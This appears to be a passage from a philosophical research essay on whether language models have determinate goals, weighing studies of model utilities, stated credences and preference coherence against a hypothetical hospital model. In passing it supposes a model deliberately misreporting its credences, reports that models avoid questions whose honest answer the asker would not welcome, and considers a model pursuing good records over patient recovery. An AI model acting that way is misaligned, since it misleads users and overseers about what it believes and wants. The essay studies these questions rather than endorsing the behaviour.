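Premise 1 would be doubtful if the desirabilities we attribute to a model made no difference to its behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, report evidence of this kind. They had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and calculated each model's utilities from its choices. These utilities predicted the same model's other choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%.

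The models then wrote competition entries in the form of essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. The prompt said that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had earlier ranked either high or low. A panel of language models compared the entries without knowing the outcomes, and preferred the one written for the high-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could do better work, since entries written with a prompt urging them to make an effort beat those written without it 76.8% of the time.

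Jeffrey's formula suggests a reply. Let O be the proposition that the sponsor funds the outcome, and assume that effort matters to the model only through O. Then

Des(effort) − Des(no effort) = [P(O|effort) − P(O|no effort)] × [Des(O) − Des(not-O)]

If a model believes the sponsor is fictional, it won't expect effort to make O more likely, so even a strong desire for O gives it no reason to work harder. This defence is plausible, but the models wrote worse entries when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, which counts somewhat against it. Consequences described in the prompt evidently have some effect on their work, though safety training could produce that effect without any belief in the sponsor. Premise 1 survives, but the utilities that fit a model's hypothetical choices may not be the desirabilities that guide its work.

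Stated credences are more closely connected with decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests this connection on cases of heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In separate conversations about the same patient, the experimenters asked a model for the probability of a condition and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability is the credence behind the decision, then for a wide class of nearly rational agents, the decision should carry no information about whether the patient has the condition beyond the stated probability. As that probability rises, decisions should also shift towards those that are better if the patient has the condition. The experimenters could test both predictions without knowing the model's utilities.

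The decisions carried information beyond the stated probabilities in all 16 combinations of model and task. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 0.6 probability of being ill, sixty of them are ill, and it diagnoses illness mostly in those sixty. It must have information about them that is missing from the number 0.6. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove the effect, but it was fairly small in the stronger models. Adding the decision to the stated probability when predicting who was ill reduced the squared error by an average of about 15% for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high or minimal reasoning.

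Decisions clearly shifted in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly in the wrong direction in only one, Llama on fever. So a strong model's stated credences give an incomplete but useful account of its decisions. They don't prove what it believes, because a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass both tests while deliberately misreporting its credences.

### Does a determinate role need a single coherent function?

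Premise 2 is too strong. Many coherent functions come within 0.005 of the hospital model's answers, but they all put its credence between 0.49 and 0.52 in the common case, and under all of them treatment is the better choice given the goal of recovery. The goal's role in that case is determinate even if nothing in the model singles out one of the functions. Credences also don't have to be coherent to guide decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on a test of the law of total probability.

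The natural repair is to count a goal's role as determinate on a condition if every coherent function that fits the model about equally well gives the same recommendation there. This weaker requirement no longer supports a general conclusion about goal concepts, but it does imply that the goal's role is indeterminate on C, where some of these functions recommend a recall and others don't.

The choice at stake also affects whether the requirement is met. If beds were so scarce that a recall had a desirability of only 0.1, doing nothing would be preferable at every credence between 0.2 and 1, so the remaining disagreement about P(A|C) would not affect the decision.

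Coherence isn't sufficient either if preferences are the only evidence, since different pairs of credences and desirabilities can fit the same preferences.

### Are a model's desirabilities stable?

Premise 3 is unproven for credences, because a model might have a coherent credence function that its reports reflect poorly. However, no experiment has found a coherent function that covers more than a narrow subject. Premise 3 also concerns desirabilities, and the evidence on those conflicts.

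Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the best case for stability. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. To allow for variation in the answers, they gave each outcome a utility with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and assumed that a model chooses x over y with a probability of

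Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 2 and 1 and the standard deviations 0.6 and 0.8, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. This formula fitted the choices of larger models better.

A model whose preferences run in a circle, from x to y to z and back to x, cannot have a single set of utilities. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples of options would form such circles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Probes could also predict the utilities from the activations, and in large models they were almost as accurate as the fitted formula.

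Another of their tests comes close to checking Jeffrey's formula. The utility of "a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028" should be the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their probabilities given that a Democrat wins. The prompt doesn't supply these probabilities, so any weighting has to come from the model itself. The gap between the two sides of the formula shrank as models became more capable. This is some evidence that credences and desirabilities fit together, though if a model assigns all the candidates about the same utility, almost any weights would roughly satisfy the formula.

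All these choices were hypothetical, but *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) required 20 models to start on whichever task they chose. Circular preferences among questions to answer were again rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67. A similar trend for professional tasks became weak and statistically insignificant when Wang and colleagues left out models that strongly favoured options in a particular position. They still count this favouritism as incoherence, which seems right, because an option's position is not part of what the model is choosing. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent.

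In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found much less stability when they varied the outcomes by degrees. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A model that prefers one version to some unrelated statement should also prefer every better version to it. They compared 100 of these series with 30 unrelated statements, asking about each pair 20 times. On average over 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the resulting sequences never fell as the versions improved. The highest figure was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

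This is a strict standard, since a drop of one answer in 20 is enough to fail, and most sequences did rise overall. When Ajayi and colleagues put two versions of the same statement side by side, the models chose the better one about 97% of the time, so the failures aren't due to confusion about which version is better. A model may prefer the fifth version to the fourth, yet choose the fourth more often against a third party's outcome. Reasoning helped every size of GPT-5.4, but larger models did not reliably do better. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini scored 74.3% and the full GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%.

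The conflict with *Utility Engineering* may be smaller than it looks. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 usually differ widely in value, so small errors rarely make the preferences among them circular. But neighbouring versions of one statement differ only slightly, and small errors can reverse their order. Goal concepts that are hard to tell apart are more like neighbouring versions than random outcomes, so Ajayi and colleagues' results are the better guide to them.

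Stability also depends on the subject. The models' preferences were most orderly for outcomes about life and species, and least orderly for personal freedom and religion. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), changes to the prompt altered which patient a model preferred in some cases. But changing the order of the cases or swapping the patients' positions had no clear effect on how the model generally prioritized patients' characteristics. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable utility in dollars can account for a model's numerical judgments. If a model values one offer at 200 dollars and another at 150, it should say that a price change of 50 dollars would make them equally good. The paper finds that the judgments don't agree in this way.

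Premise 3 therefore overstates the evidence. Models' desirabilities are fairly stable for outcomes that differ greatly but much less stable for outcomes that differ slightly.

### Four verdicts

| Verdict on the role of the goal concept | What would have to be true | What it implies for the hospital model |
|---|---|---|
| Determinate | All suitable functions agree on every condition and in every context | The model has one goal, even for patients with wrong files |
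| Determinate within a context | They agree within each context, but not between contexts | It may want recovery when it writes to doctors and good records when it compiles statistics |
| Determinate only over common conditions | They agree on common conditions and disagree on some rare ones | It wants ill patients treated if their files are right, but nothing settles what it wants if they are wrong |
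| Indeterminate | They disagree even on common conditions | Nothing settles what it wants for any patient |

Full determinacy requires very small errors. In the hospital example, every suitable function recommends a recall only if the errors are below about 0.0024. The most coherent model in Andrews and Sarkar's tests had average errors this small only on questions about stock returns, and its worst errors would allow any value of P(A|C) from 0 to 1. Asking about A directly on the supposition of C avoids the division, but *Latent Coherence* left out rare conditions, so its results don't show that models have settled answers for them.

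Defining the role separately for each context deals with a model that plays different characters or gives different answers in different conversations. It doesn't deal with C, because wrong files are as rare within one conversation as they are overall.

A model with no determinate goals at all would be unlikely to behave as consistently as models do in ordinary cases. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predict most of its others, circular preferences are rare in capable models, and diagnoses usually follow stated probabilities in roughly the right way.

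The evidence best fits the view that a goal concept has a determinate narrow role under common conditions. When contexts disagree, the role is determinate only within a single context. For most patients, recovery and a record of recovery go together, and the hospital model's credences and desirabilities determine what it should do. This view does not imply that the model has a vague mixture of two goals.

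It matters how often the separating condition occurs, regardless of how similar the two goals sound. "The user is helped" and "the user is pleased" are also usually true together, but often only one is true when the truth is unwelcome. Wang and colleagues found that all 20 of their models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. They estimated that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Other features of the questions might explain part of this, but frequent conflicts at least let an experimenter see which goal a model's choices favor.

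Designers can make a separating condition common. If they put wrong files into the training data until the model gave C a probability of 0.2, the same errors of 0.005 would leave P(A|C) between about 0.46 and 0.54, and a recall would clearly serve the goal of recovery. If the model still did nothing, that would be good evidence that its goal was the record. This method works only for conditions that somebody has thought of, so it would not settle which goal the model has when, for example, two patients with the same name have each other's files.
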